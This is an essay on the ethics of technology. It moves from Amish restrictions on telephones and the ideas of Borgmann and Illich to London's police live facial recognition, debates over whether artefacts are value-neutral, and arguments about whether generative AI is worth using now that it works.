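### Telephones at the end of the lane

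The families who gave up their telephones still wanted to call a doctor when they needed one, so groups of households put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Many booths now have answering machines. Amish America's *Not An Outhouse* explains that callers leave a message on a family's extension, and somebody walks out later to collect it. Businesses gradually moved telephones closer to their workshops, though some still advertise a best time to call, such as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner will be by the telephone outside. The very conservative Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York won't speak into a telephone and ask their neighbours to make calls for them.

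Building contractors brought mobile phones into Amish communities in the early 1990s, because new housing developments had no landlines yet. Nolt thinks most districts would gradually have accepted them if they had remained simple telephones. But once phones had internet access, they brought something into the house that the churches already banned. In 2014 an Amish businessman told teenagers in Lancaster County that people cannot make consistently good choices by themselves, and that a personal phone makes every choice a private one.

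Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a settlement where about 100 construction crews left each day and needed a way to phone. Local inventors connected an old-fashioned desk telephone to a "black box" that used the mobile network and drew power from a car's cigarette lighter. The crew shares the phone, everyone nearby can hear the conversation, and it cannot send texts or reach the internet. It is deliberately too bulky to carry around comfortably. Nolt found districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had given up their mobile phones for a similar arrangement with a cordless handset.

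Computers have been treated the same way. In 2005 a horse-and-buggy Mennonite named Allen Hoover built the Classic Word Processor, which handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no modem, sound, photographs or games. A furniture maker whom Ems calls Daniel risked losing business because his customers had moved their ordering online, so he now uses a service that turns email into faxes.

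### One cause for the benefit and the loss

Suppose a farmer wants to know whether his cousin has recovered from a fever. Without a telephone, he must drive his buggy over or ask a neighbour who has been there. A telephone saves him the trip, but it also removes a reason to visit. Promoters and opponents of the telephone pointed to this same effect. The church feared more or less that calls would replace such visits, and one advertisement of the time praised the pleasure of making "a telephone visit to relatives or friends".

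The Amish objection to the telephone differs from the objection to leaded petrol. Poisoning was a side effect of the lead, so refineries could remove it and still sell petrol that prevented engine knock. The telephone can't be fixed in the same way, because it is useful for saving a farmer the trip to see someone, and the objection is that he no longer makes the trip. Clearer lines and cheaper calls would only make him visit less.

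Making a telephone less convenient can help, however, and the Amish have been doing this for over a century. A booth 200 yards away is near enough for calling a doctor but too far for a chat. The walk discourages calls that people would make only because they were easy. The benefit and the loss both come from convenience, but reducing one needn't reduce the other equally, because a phone within walking distance is enough to save lives, while bringing it closer mostly replaces visits.

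All of this assumes that telephones replace visits, and the evidence for that is thin. The Beachy Amish, who went on to adopt tractors, electricity and cars, are a poor comparison. They had left a stricter church partly because they disliked its discipline, so they would probably have changed faster with or without telephones. On the other side, Diane Michelfelder's *Technological ethics in a different voice* (2010) uses a study of women's telephone calls to argue that some devices support human relationships. In 1898 a village newspaper also reported that farmers were talking along their barbed-wire fences, which relieved some of the loneliness of farm life. Calling a cousin two miles away may well replace a visit, but a call to a sister in Ohio more likely replaces a letter, or nothing.

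### Borgmann's hearth

The philosopher Albert Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, found the same pattern in home heating and made it the basis of a theory of modern technology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A wood stove gave warmth only if the family worked for it. In his example the father cut the wood, the children kept the firebox full, the mother built the fire, and the household gathered around it.
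2. People think of warmth as what the stove was for. Borgmann calls this the commodity, and he calls the equipment that supplies it the machinery.
3. Engineers improve heating by making warmth more available, which means quicker, safer, easier and present in every room. They do this by removing the work, the waiting and the reason to sit together.
4. The work and the gathering had given people skills, duties and company, so these disappear too.

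Borgmann calls equipment like central heating a device, and he counts the telephone as a device whose commodity is communication. A better furnace cannot restore what the stove provided, because a furnace is better the less it requires of the family. He therefore rejects the value-neutrality thesis, which says that only the uses of a technology can be good or bad. He grants, however, that the thesis holds for any single use considered on its own.

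The first three steps are fairly safe, but critics have attacked the fourth. Several, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, say that Borgmann romanticises work that people did to keep from freezing. The mother who got up in the dark to build the fire might have seen its contribution to family life differently. Peter-Paul Verbeek adds that Borgmann conflates the effort an activity takes with its meaning. A CD player removes the effort of making music, but people can still listen with complete attention, and more people get to hear music.

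Borgmann distinguished good burdens, like cooking a meal for friends, from bad ones, like dying of cholera. He wanted people to limit devices where they crowd out the good burdens, but not to tear out their furnaces. He also treated the difference between devices and other things as a matter of degree. These concessions make his position more believable but harder to apply, because somebody has to decide which burdens are worth keeping, and he admitted that there is no test for that.

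He also took the claim about better models further than the Amish case requires. He described a jogger whose employer offers her a simulator that perfectly reproduces her favourite mountain trail, including the smell of the pines. He thought she would still lose something by accepting it, because she could switch the mountain on and off at will and would never have to brave the weather. Perhaps she would, but her loss is much more disputable than the farmer's, because his cousin notices when he stops coming and nobody is similarly affected by the jogger's choice.

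### Illich's roads

*Tools for Conviviality*, Ivan Illich's 1973 book, makes an argument that depends less on what anyone finds meaningful. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls a product. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink in the shops, a thirsty man could still drink water. Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for cases where one type of product takes over a need and pushes out what people used to do for themselves.

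His main example is the car. At first it helps its owner cover distances that already exist. As more people drive, governments build highways through the places where people walk, and homes, shops and jobs spread out. Eventually a person without a car cannot get to work, though her grandmother walked there. A car is now extremely useful to her, but only compared with walking in a city that other people have rebuilt for cars, so part of its usefulness is in solving a problem that cars created.

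The definition of usefulness given at the beginning, helping people compared with the next best way, therefore has a weakness, because a technology can become more useful by making the next best way worse. Illich observed that "many more people are against cars than are against driving them". This resembles the collective trap in social media, except that students could leave that trap in an afternoon if they all deleted their accounts together, while people in Los Angeles would still live 15 miles from work if they all gave up driving tomorrow.

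Making cars better doesn't remove this objection either. Illich pointed out that when consumers organise to get safer cars and wider roads, people trust cars more and society depends on them more, which leaves people who walk worse off.

The argument is good, but he took it too far. He praised the slow trucks that carried Mexican villagers and their pigs to market in the 1930s, and complained, fairly, that new highways had benefited few people: fewer than 1 per cent of the population in two Mexican states had travelled more than 15 miles in any one hour of 1970. But he did not specify how fast is too fast, and he extended the same criticism to schools and hospitals, where the benefits often far outweigh the drawback of being unable to manage without the institution. He also predicted that efforts to feed the hungry would lead to worse starvation by 1985, but the world's harvests grew faster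 than its population.

In 1910 the telephone was not compulsory in Illich's sense, because a Lancaster farmer could refuse one and carry on farming. Daniel's position a century later was different because his customers, though they had never asked him to go online, had stopped ordering any other way.

### Members who disagree

The Amish baptise people who are old enough to choose, so nobody is born under a lifelong promise to keep the Ordnung. This makes its rules easier to defend than a law that bound everyone. Whether a telephone is permissible also depends on who is using it, since an Amish woman who installs one in her kitchen breaks a promise that her Methodist neighbour never made.

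The choice to join is less free than it sounds. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, and nearly everyone they love belongs to the church. A person who joins and later breaks the rules can be cut off from them by shunning, which Ems, who admires much about the Amish, says can be devastating. In an essay published by Baylor University (2024), a writer who grew up Mennonite explains that one of two third cousins has a mobile phone and the other does not because their great-grandmothers, who were sisters, took opposite sides when a congregation split in 1895.

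Churches can handle disagreement more gently. The Old Order Mennonites of Lancaster County had a similar dispute, and their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones. In 1907, after an old and very conservative deacon begged him to avoid a split, he agreed to let everyone except the clergy own them.

Many Amish now quietly ignore the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their churches forbade it, including a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as room to adapt rather than hypocrisy, and her interviews with church leaders support that view. But she interviewed about 30 influential members, and people the church had expelled might have described the same flexibility differently. If a minister can use Facebook because his intentions are good, a young carpenter may fairly ask why he can't. Scholars also disagree about how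 long the arrangement can last. The psychologist Charles Jantzi wondered in 2017 whether social media would prove a "fatal error" for Amish life, in an article that Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* discusses.

### Living next to people who have telephones

The Amish rely heavily on technology they won't own. They ride in other people's cars, and the black-box phone works only because millions of other customers pay for the mobile network. Critics can reasonably suspect the Amish of enjoying the benefits while leaving the spiritual risk to their neighbours.

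Nolt replies that the Amish aim to limit how independent each person can become, not to avoid contact with machines, and a man who has to ask for a lift still depends on somebody. This seems right, and it shows that whether someone can consistently use a thing depends on what exactly he objects to. An Amish man who objects to having a car always at hand can consistently ride in his neighbour's, because it isn't always at hand. A vegetarian who objects to killing animals can't defend eating his neighbour's steak in the same way, since an animal was killed for that steak too.

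Amish life shows that a community can keep telephones at a distance in a country full of them, but not that the whole country could. Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, argues that the Amish choose tools that reinforce their way of life. Peaceful Societies, summarising his article, explains that they also keep some old tools because these set them apart. That reason depends on other people using newer ones, since a buggy can mark its driver as Amish only while others drive cars.

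### Without a shared faith

Amish districts can ask whether a telephone serves their way of life because their members broadly agree on what that way of life is. In a city, where people disagree about how to live, it is harder to say what a device would damage. Borgmann's critics call him paternalistic because of this disagreement, since some people might be happy with central heating and television.

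He replied that the state already takes sides. When a council builds a car park instead of a square, it shapes how people spend their Saturdays, even if it claims to let them decide for themselves what a good life is. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the council should adopt Borgmann's idea of the good life. His milder proposals, such as playing fields and jazz festivals, would offend hardly anyone, but his proposal that the government fund religious celebrations would be much harder to justify to the atheists.

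Illich's argument fits a divided society better. He held that a person's liberty should be limited only to protect other people's equal liberty. A road that makes walking impossible takes away people's liberty to walk, whether or not walking is morally good for them. Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary* notes that he defined his own ideal, conviviality, as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence", but a person can reject that ideal and still want a pavement. However, his argument covers fewer cases. It can justify keeping cash, paper forms and counter staff for people who don't want a smartphone, but it can't justify putting the telephone in a booth, because a neighbour's telephone doesn't stop anyone from visiting.

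The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, suggests borrowing the Amish method without the religion, by deciding what matters to you and judging each tool by its effect on that. This works well for something like a video game, whose drawbacks mainly affect the player. It works less well for visiting, because a man in Chicago who throws away his phone won't get more visits from his friends unless they change their habits too. Groups much smaller than a country can make such a change together without sharing a religion. A family, for example, can keep phones away from the dinner table as long as its members agree on what dinner is for.

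## Facial recognition: an objection that grows as the technology improves

An Amish church that restricts telephones because calls replace visits has no reason to relax the rule when sound quality improves. A similar objection to police use of facial recognition is that cheap, accurate identification of anyone in a public place threatens liberty. Another objection is that the software mistakes innocent people for criminals, and does so more often with some groups than with others. Improving the software addresses the mistakes but increases the threat to liberty.

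Both complaints came up in a recent London lawsuit, which the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) summarises. In February 2024 officers of the Metropolitan Police (the Met) stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, because their software had matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, complained that she had begun to avoid protests and public events where the police used the software, as Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. Software that could tell brothers apart would have spared Thompson, but it would have given Carlo another reason to avoid those events.

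### Mistakes

Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Police can use it to search a database for the person in a photograph, or to compare everyone who walks past a live camera with a watchlist. Either way, somebody has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. Setting it lower identifies more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

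The best-known evidence of unequal errors is *Gender Shades*, which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's product misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5 per cent and Microsoft's 20.8 per cent. None misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In a follow-up published in 2019, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0, 4.1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. Campaigners often cited the original figures against police use of facial recognition, although guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them.

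The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well programs can find a person in a database of photographs, which is the task that matters to police. In 2014 the best program failed in 4 per cent of searches of a large database. By 2018 the figure was 0.2 per cent, and the best programs in NIST's running test now miss roughly one search in a thousand. Differences in false matches between demographic groups have shrunk more slowly. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others, though a few of the most accurate showed no detectable difference when they searched a database. In the current results, false match rates still differ between groups, even for some programs that seldom miss a match. Most of the test photographs are also of fairly good quality, and faces on a crowded street at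 dusk are harder to match.

A campaign against facial recognition that rests on error rates needs another argument when the rates fall. In 2018 Big Brother Watch reported that 98 per cent of the Met's live matches had been wrong, but the comparable figure is now about half of one per cent. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, partly because the force had not properly checked its software for bias. The force and the Met then commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the laboratory found the system balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the Met uses. The laboratory found more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds, so its findings are reassuring only while the police keep the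 threshold high.

In the United States, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021 unless the legislature authorised it. The legislature did so in 2022, on condition that the software scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy in a NIST test and that its accuracy varied little between demographic groups. Vendors could meet that condition with better engineering. But the same law forbade local police to track an identified person through public places in real time, however accurate the software was.

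The campaigners were right to complain about mistakes. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph with footage from the shop. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit by agreeing that its police would not arrest people based on a match alone. The agreement provides real protection, but Detroit police still use the software.

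### Accurate identification

The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger made the case against accurate facial recognition in a 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. They start from what they call obscurity, the privacy people have in public because identifying and following them would take too much work. A woman who walks into a clinic or a union meeting does so in full view, but most of the people who see her don't know who she is, and a detective would need days to follow her around.

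Facial recognition removes most of the cost of tracking people. Someone who leaves her phone at home can still be identified by her face. Governments already hold named photographs of most adults, for passports and driving licences, and cities already have cameras, so the police may need little more than software. Hartzog and Selinger expected people who knew they could be identified anywhere to become more careful about where they went and whom they met. They also expected officials to keep finding new uses for the technology, so they did not trust regulation to hold and wanted a ban.

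In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police identified him, apparently from pictures on social media, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The police had identified him correctly, so a lower error rate would not have protected him.

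The evidence that facial recognition deters lawful protest is weaker for democracies such as Britain than for Russia. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, more than a third of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. Such answers are only a rough guide to behaviour, and evidence that attendance has actually fallen is hard to find. Hartzog and Selinger's objection therefore depends on a prediction about how governments and citizens will behave. That prediction could be wrong, but a lower error rate would not disprove it.

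### What the London cameras have achieved

The Met says that live facial recognition works and cites its arrest figures as support. It reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, over 1,400 of which led to a charge or caution. Those arrested include more than 100 sex offenders. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, 549 of them of people wanted by the courts.

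The Met later mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London, for a six-month pilot. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that those arrested there included a registered sex offender, who went to prison for two years. The railway police's own trial went much worse. It cost £320,000 and produced one false match, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

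| | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Met, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 962 | 31 |
| Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | 173 | about 37 |
| Railway police trial | over 500,000 | none directly | 0 |

The arrests show that the cameras find wanted people. We can't judge how useful that is from the arrest total alone, without knowing what the same officers could have done with the same hours and money. They might have found some of the 549 people wanted by the courts by visiting their homes. Others had presumably been avoiding the police, and an ordinary patrol would rarely pick them out of a crowd as a camera can. The railway result suggests that a lot depends on where the cameras are and who is on the watchlist. Still, it would be hard to argue from these figures that live facial recognition is useless to the police.

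#### Which error rate

The Met gives its false alert rate as 0.0003 per cent of the faces it scanned. *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* points out that the same 10 mistakes make up 0.48 per cent of the 2,077 alerts. The lower figure is the risk to a person walking past, about 1 in 315,000. The higher one matters to an officer deciding how firmly to treat someone the system has flagged. About one alert in 208 is wrong, which is still a low rate by the standards of police work.

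The more serious dispute is about race. Eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the Met's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but whether the imbalance is significant depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. About 13.5 per cent of Londoners are Black. If the crowds had matched the city, eight or more of 10 false alerts would involve Black people by chance about four times in a million. That probability would reach one in 20 only if about half the people scanned were Black.

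Black passers-by can face more false alerts even if the software is unbiased. A false alert requires somebody on the watchlist who looks like the passer-by, so a watchlist with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances to be mistaken for someone. Retraining the software would not change that. The burden on each person is tiny, but it falls unequally, and the police decide who goes on the list.

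#### Public support

The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, also says that around 80 per cent of Londoners support live facial recognition. After the Met won in court, he said the question was no longer whether to use it but "why we would choose not to". Public support matters to some extent because the public pays for the police and gets the protection, but it matters less against an objection about protest, because the people with most to fear from being identified at a demonstration are usually a minority, and often an unpopular one.

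### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act restricts live identification however accurate it is. Since 2 February 2025 it has forbidden police to use "real-time" biometric identification at a distance in publicly accessible places, except where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
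- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a member state has to pass its own law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority has to approve each one. In an emergency, the police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. A man wanted by a court for a minor offence can trigger an alert in London, but the exceptions wouldn't let police in Brussels scan a street for him.

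The prohibition covers only live scanning. Searches of recorded footage are subject to looser rules, although they can reveal just as much about who attended a march. In October 2026 French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to a report listed in Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

#### The British courts

English law has no equivalent prohibition. In April 2026 the High Court rejected the claim by Thompson and Carlo that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The policy allows live facial recognition in crime and missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be nearby. The software must immediately delete the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match.

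Page explains that the Met finds hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one on three years of crime data. Those in the top 25 per cent for their police area qualify. This limits officers' choices, as the court held. But the ranking is relative, so a quarter of the grid would presumably still qualify if crime in London halved.

Rowley called the judgment a victory for public safety, but the court said it was not concerned with the merits of the technology as a policing tool. It refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because they did not help with the legal question. The claimants had not argued that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle, or that the policy was disproportionate. Page adds that the claimants, in the court's words, "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination, and that the court declined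 to speculate about permanent cameras. So the judgment shows that the Met had clear enough rules, but leaves open whether it should use live facial recognition at all. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

#### The new British rules

On 4 November 2026 the government promised legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that a Police Reform Bill would contain the rules for England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, and that the biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants the safeguards defined.

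Campaigners had raised concerns beyond errors in the preceding consultation. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) stresses how intrusive the technology is and how far it has spread without any specific legislation. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asked for rules based on what a tool is for, such as identifying or profiling people, whatever technology it uses. That would stop a police force from escaping the rules by switching from recognising faces to recognising how people walk.

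### Whether the fault can lie in the camera

The same camera could catch a rapist in Croydon and a peaceful protester in Moscow. This makes it tempting to judge only what people do with the camera, in line with the value-neutrality thesis that Borgmann rejected. Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don't Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, defends it at length. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

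1. If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. Nobody can do this.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second premise by imagining the blueprint of a road bridge. Someone who claims that the bridge contains a value can point to its height on the blueprint, but that is only a number, like the depth of the roadbed. Pitt finds bricks and stones in the bridge itself, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He also asks whose values an artefact would contain. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a route to a professional career. The trivial sense is that engineers weigh things like cost against safety in their designs, but people make such judgements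 in every decision, so this isn't special to technology.

#### Winner's bridges

Pitt chose a bridge because of Winner (1986), who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that artefacts can be political in two ways. One way is for a design to settle a dispute within a community. Winner's example is some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He says the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and therefore the poor and Black people who relied on buses to reach places like Jones Beach.

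Historians have disputed this story. Bernward Joerges argued in 1999 that the evidence for Moses's motive was thin, and that the rules of the parkways excluded buses anyway. In the same year Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper pointed to a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. Winner has another example that doesn't depend on the bridges. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago factory that made worse castings at a higher cost. He abandoned them after three years, but by then they had been very useful to him, because they had let him replace the skilled workers who ran the union.

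Winner also claims that some technologies require a certain kind of political order, or at least fit one kind much better than others. An atom bomb needs a strict chain of command. Widespread use of plutonium as fuel might lead to background checks and covert surveillance, because somebody could steal it. Live facial recognition seems to be one of these technologies, since it needs a central list of faces and somebody with the authority to decide who goes on it. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner also compares faces, but it needs neither. So if anything here is political by nature, it is the combination of cameras, watchlist and police, not the method of comparing faces.

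#### Miller's reply and its critic

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. He answers the first by saying that values in artefacts often work because people don't notice them. A city can fit a bench with bars that stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by see only a bench. He answers the second by saying that people can sometimes read values off a design. His test is that an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform some value-laden function effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. He argues that this is not trivial, because artefacts last. If Winner is right about Moses, the bridges kept buses out long after official attitudes to segregation had changed.

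Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks his arguments fail. People could still identify a value they overlook, so the bench example doesn't refute the first premise. Miller also says that a danger sign embodies safety because only a sign with the right shape and reflectiveness will warn drivers. Pitt could accept this and reply that the metal is still the same whatever people read on it.

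Heyndels blames a mistake that Miller does not correct, treating an artefact as a mere physical object. A hammer can malfunction, unlike a lump of steel, because somebody made it to do something. Joerges and Winner disagreed about what Moses's bridges were for, and they argued from historical evidence. If researchers can discover what an artefact is for, they can also discover whether that purpose is decent. On this account, an artefact embodies a bad value when its makers intended something bad and most people use it that way. It may also do so when it contributes to an unfair system that nobody intended.

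This answers Pitt better than Miller's theory does, but neither theory shows that live facial recognition is bad in itself. A police camera passes Miller's test because it has an obvious respectable purpose, whereas bars on a bench may have no purpose except to keep people from lying down. On Heyndels's account, the verdict depends on what most of the cameras do, which may differ between London and Moscow. The eight false alerts out of 10 might count as an unfair contribution, but that would be a reason to fix the watchlist or the software. The case for a ban therefore has to rest on what people are likely to do with the technology.

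### Banning something neutral

Some people think that an ethical case against using a technology must fail. *On Guns and other Devices* describes how the American National Rifle Association argues that because guns are innocent means, there should be no gun control. On this argument, only the shooter does wrong, so the law should punish the shooter rather than restrict guns.

The conclusion doesn't follow. After a man shot dead 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, Britain banned almost all private handguns. Nearly all the owners were target shooters who had harmed nobody. Parliament could justify the ban without believing that handguns were evil in themselves, as long as it believed that some owner would eventually do something terrible, that the police could not reliably identify him beforehand, and that the loss to target shooters was small by comparison.

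Suppose a technology's good uses bring a benefit B, its bad uses would do harm H if nobody prevented them, and rules about use would prevent a share p of that harm. With rules, society gets B − (1 − p)H. With a ban that works, it gets zero, because it gives up the benefit and avoids the harm. The ban is therefore better whenever (1 − p)H is greater than B. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, rules have to prevent at least 90 per cent of it to do as well as a ban. Every term concerns how the technology is used, so a person who accepts the value-neutrality thesis can still support the ban.

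Miller objects that this makes the case too weak. He imagines engineers asked to build death camps. If the camps were neutral, he says, the engineers would have to weigh good uses against bad ones, when they should simply refuse. But a moral constraint can forbid the act of building a gas chamber for people who intend murder, whether or not the chamber itself is morally neutral. Miller is right that an argument from expected uses would lapse if the bad uses became unlikely or easy to prevent, but that seems the right result for police cameras.

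#### How hard misuse is to prevent

Misuse of live facial recognition is hard to prevent because a system that looks for rapists can be made to look for protesters just by changing the watchlist, and people in the street can't see who is on it. A court may rule in a protester's favor years later, as one did for Glukhin, but that is too late to protect the protest.

London's cameras have not been used on protesters in this way, and the Met's policy requires senior approval, street signs and an assessment of the effect on protest. But the uses have been spreading. The Met first mounted cameras on vans, then on lampposts in Croydon, and planned permanent ones for Oxford Street in December 2026. The government has also defended live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*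 (2026). In the same piece, a campaigner at the3million warned that erroneous records could cause people to be wrongly flagged. Better recognition wouldn't help them, because the camera would identify them correctly and the record would still be wrong.

The case for a ban is weaker against a van that parks for an afternoon beside a sign than against a permanent network. Miller's point about how long artefacts last applies here even if cameras contain no values, because a network built by a trustworthy government will still be there for the next government. Winner observed that a society has most freedom to choose when it first introduces a technology, before money and habit fix it in place. A complete ban would give up a real benefit, given the 962 arrests in a year. The European rule gives up less, because it still lets police search for a kidnapped child, with approval from someone outside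 the police. But its exceptions could leave permanent cameras on the street, and a future government would then need only a new law and a new list to use them for other purposes.

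## Generative AI: from "it does not work" to "it works and I will not use it"

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The best-known kind, the large language model (LLM), learns patterns from a vast amount of human writing and powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also powers agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing any errors.

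In the first years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, critics often said that generative AI was wrong to use and did not work. The claim that it did not work has since faded, as complaints about facial recognition's error rates did. By late 2026, some firm opponents say that it works very well but oppose it as much as ever.

### Two years of argument

Molly White's *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, published in April 2024, is an early example of this shift. White, a prominent critic of cryptocurrency, admitted that ethical worries had made her reluctant to try the tools, and that she dismissed them too quickly after some poor first results. When she took more time, a chatbot found real mistakes in her newsletter, though it also flagged some that weren't there, and coding assistants handled short, repetitive jobs well. She compared the tools to an inexperienced and sometimes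 sloppy intern. She also warned that critics who call AI useless weaken their own case, because readers who have benefited from it will stop believing them.

White still concluded that the benefits "seem to pale in comparison to the costs". Her conclusion combines a low estimate of the benefits with a high estimate of the costs, and the low estimate is now more than two years old. Anyone who accepted her argument in 2024 has to weigh the benefits against the costs again.

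In June 2025 the blogger Andy Masley tried to separate the claim that chatbots are useful in specific cases from the claim that they are good overall. He had written that the world would be better without TikTok but that it would be silly to call it useless to its users, and that he felt the same about chatbots. A reader asked how he could believe both without an unusual definition of "useful". Masley answered with other examples. He would prefer a world without nuclear weapons, but they are extremely useful to the countries that have them. The American students who used TikTok but would have paid to have everyone quit are a better example.

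Masley's distinction is correct, and he applies it fairly, since he sketches how a critic could grant that chatbots are useful and still think they do more harm than good. One of his commenters explained why people miss the distinction. AI companies promise that chatbots will change everything, rather than selling them as tools for a few jobs, so a critic who admits that a chatbot sorted her list may feel she has conceded that larger promise too.

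The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026) argue in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* that it is untenable to recognise the harms of AI while defending its "responsible" use. They complain, for example, about users who think AI is dangerous for other people but trust themselves to be careful. They ask a journalist tempted by these tools what the tools can do that older methods can't, what evidence she has that the tools work as advertised, and whether the result is valuable enough to outweigh the ethical problems.

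Those are good questions, but a journalist might have good answers. If she does, her use is responsible by Bender and Muldowney's own test. They can rule this out only by assuming that nobody will ever pass the test. That assumption is a prediction about what the tools can do, and it becomes more likely to be wrong each year.

Tim Bray, a software developer who helped create the data format XML, writes in *Can AI Be Made Ethical?* (2026) that an LLM can produce good, reliable, well-tested code faster than he can. He thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the output as slop in 2025, but that doing so now means underestimating an enemy. He still declines to use it because he thinks the industry steals from writers and artists, uses too much energy and wages class war. So he expects to spend days on a boring and complicated set of tests that he would like a computer to write.

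### How useful it is in late 2026

For programmers, the evidence has changed quickly. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025, although the developers believed they had worked faster. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, so the results would understate the benefit. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes a passage in which METR says that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that it had only very weak evidence of how much.

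A developer's refusal to work without a tool is evidence of the tool's value, but it is imperfect evidence because the developers in the first study misjudged their own speed. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write code and found that the best predictor of feeling productive with AI was how many lines of generated code a person accepted at once. People who accept a lot of code can therefore feel productive even when the code is wrong.

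To avoid relying on self-assessment, the research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job, AI had failed every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested newer models, and none met the standard for an employee. Still, an assistant that does two-thirds of a job properly would have surprised White in 2024, and a tool can be very useful without being able to replace the person who uses it.

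### Bowman's question

In *Against Vibes Part 2*, written in March 2026, William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, assumes for the sake of argument that generative models are useful and asks whether people ought to use them. He sorts the usual objections into resources, intellectual property, slop (poor output), employment and power. About slop, he asks, "If the models improve, do they become ethical to use?" He thinks a yes suggests that the objection was technical all along.

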